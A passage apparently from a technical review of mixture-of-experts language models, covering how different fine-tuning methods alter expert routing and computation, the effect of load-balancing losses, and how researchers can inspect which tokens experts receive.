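| Training selected experts only | What those experts compute, and what experts in higher layers receive |
| Training routers only | What experts receive, since their own weights are unchanged |
| Reinforcement learning | Inputs and outputs during the model's own long responses |
| Adding experts | Whether the old experts still receive their usual tokens |

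Any causal claim needs a new removal test in all of these cases. The rows for attention and for selected experts are based on the experiments by Wang, Li and Li described earlier. The row for reinforcement learning is mostly a precaution, because the studies of lasting change have compared weights and neuron rankings rather than routes.

It also helps to know whether the developer used a load-balancing loss. When Bar Joseph and colleagues switched it off, expert assignments stayed closer to those of the pretrained model, consistent with Lee and colleagues' findings for Moonlight.

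A researcher can check which tokens each expert receives with relatively few examples, since usage frequencies settle after between a hundred and a thousand. The examples should include complete responses as well as prompts. Checking what experts compute takes more work, but a researcher who cares about only a few experts can read the passages that activate them most strongly, along with ordinary ones, without labelling the whole model again.
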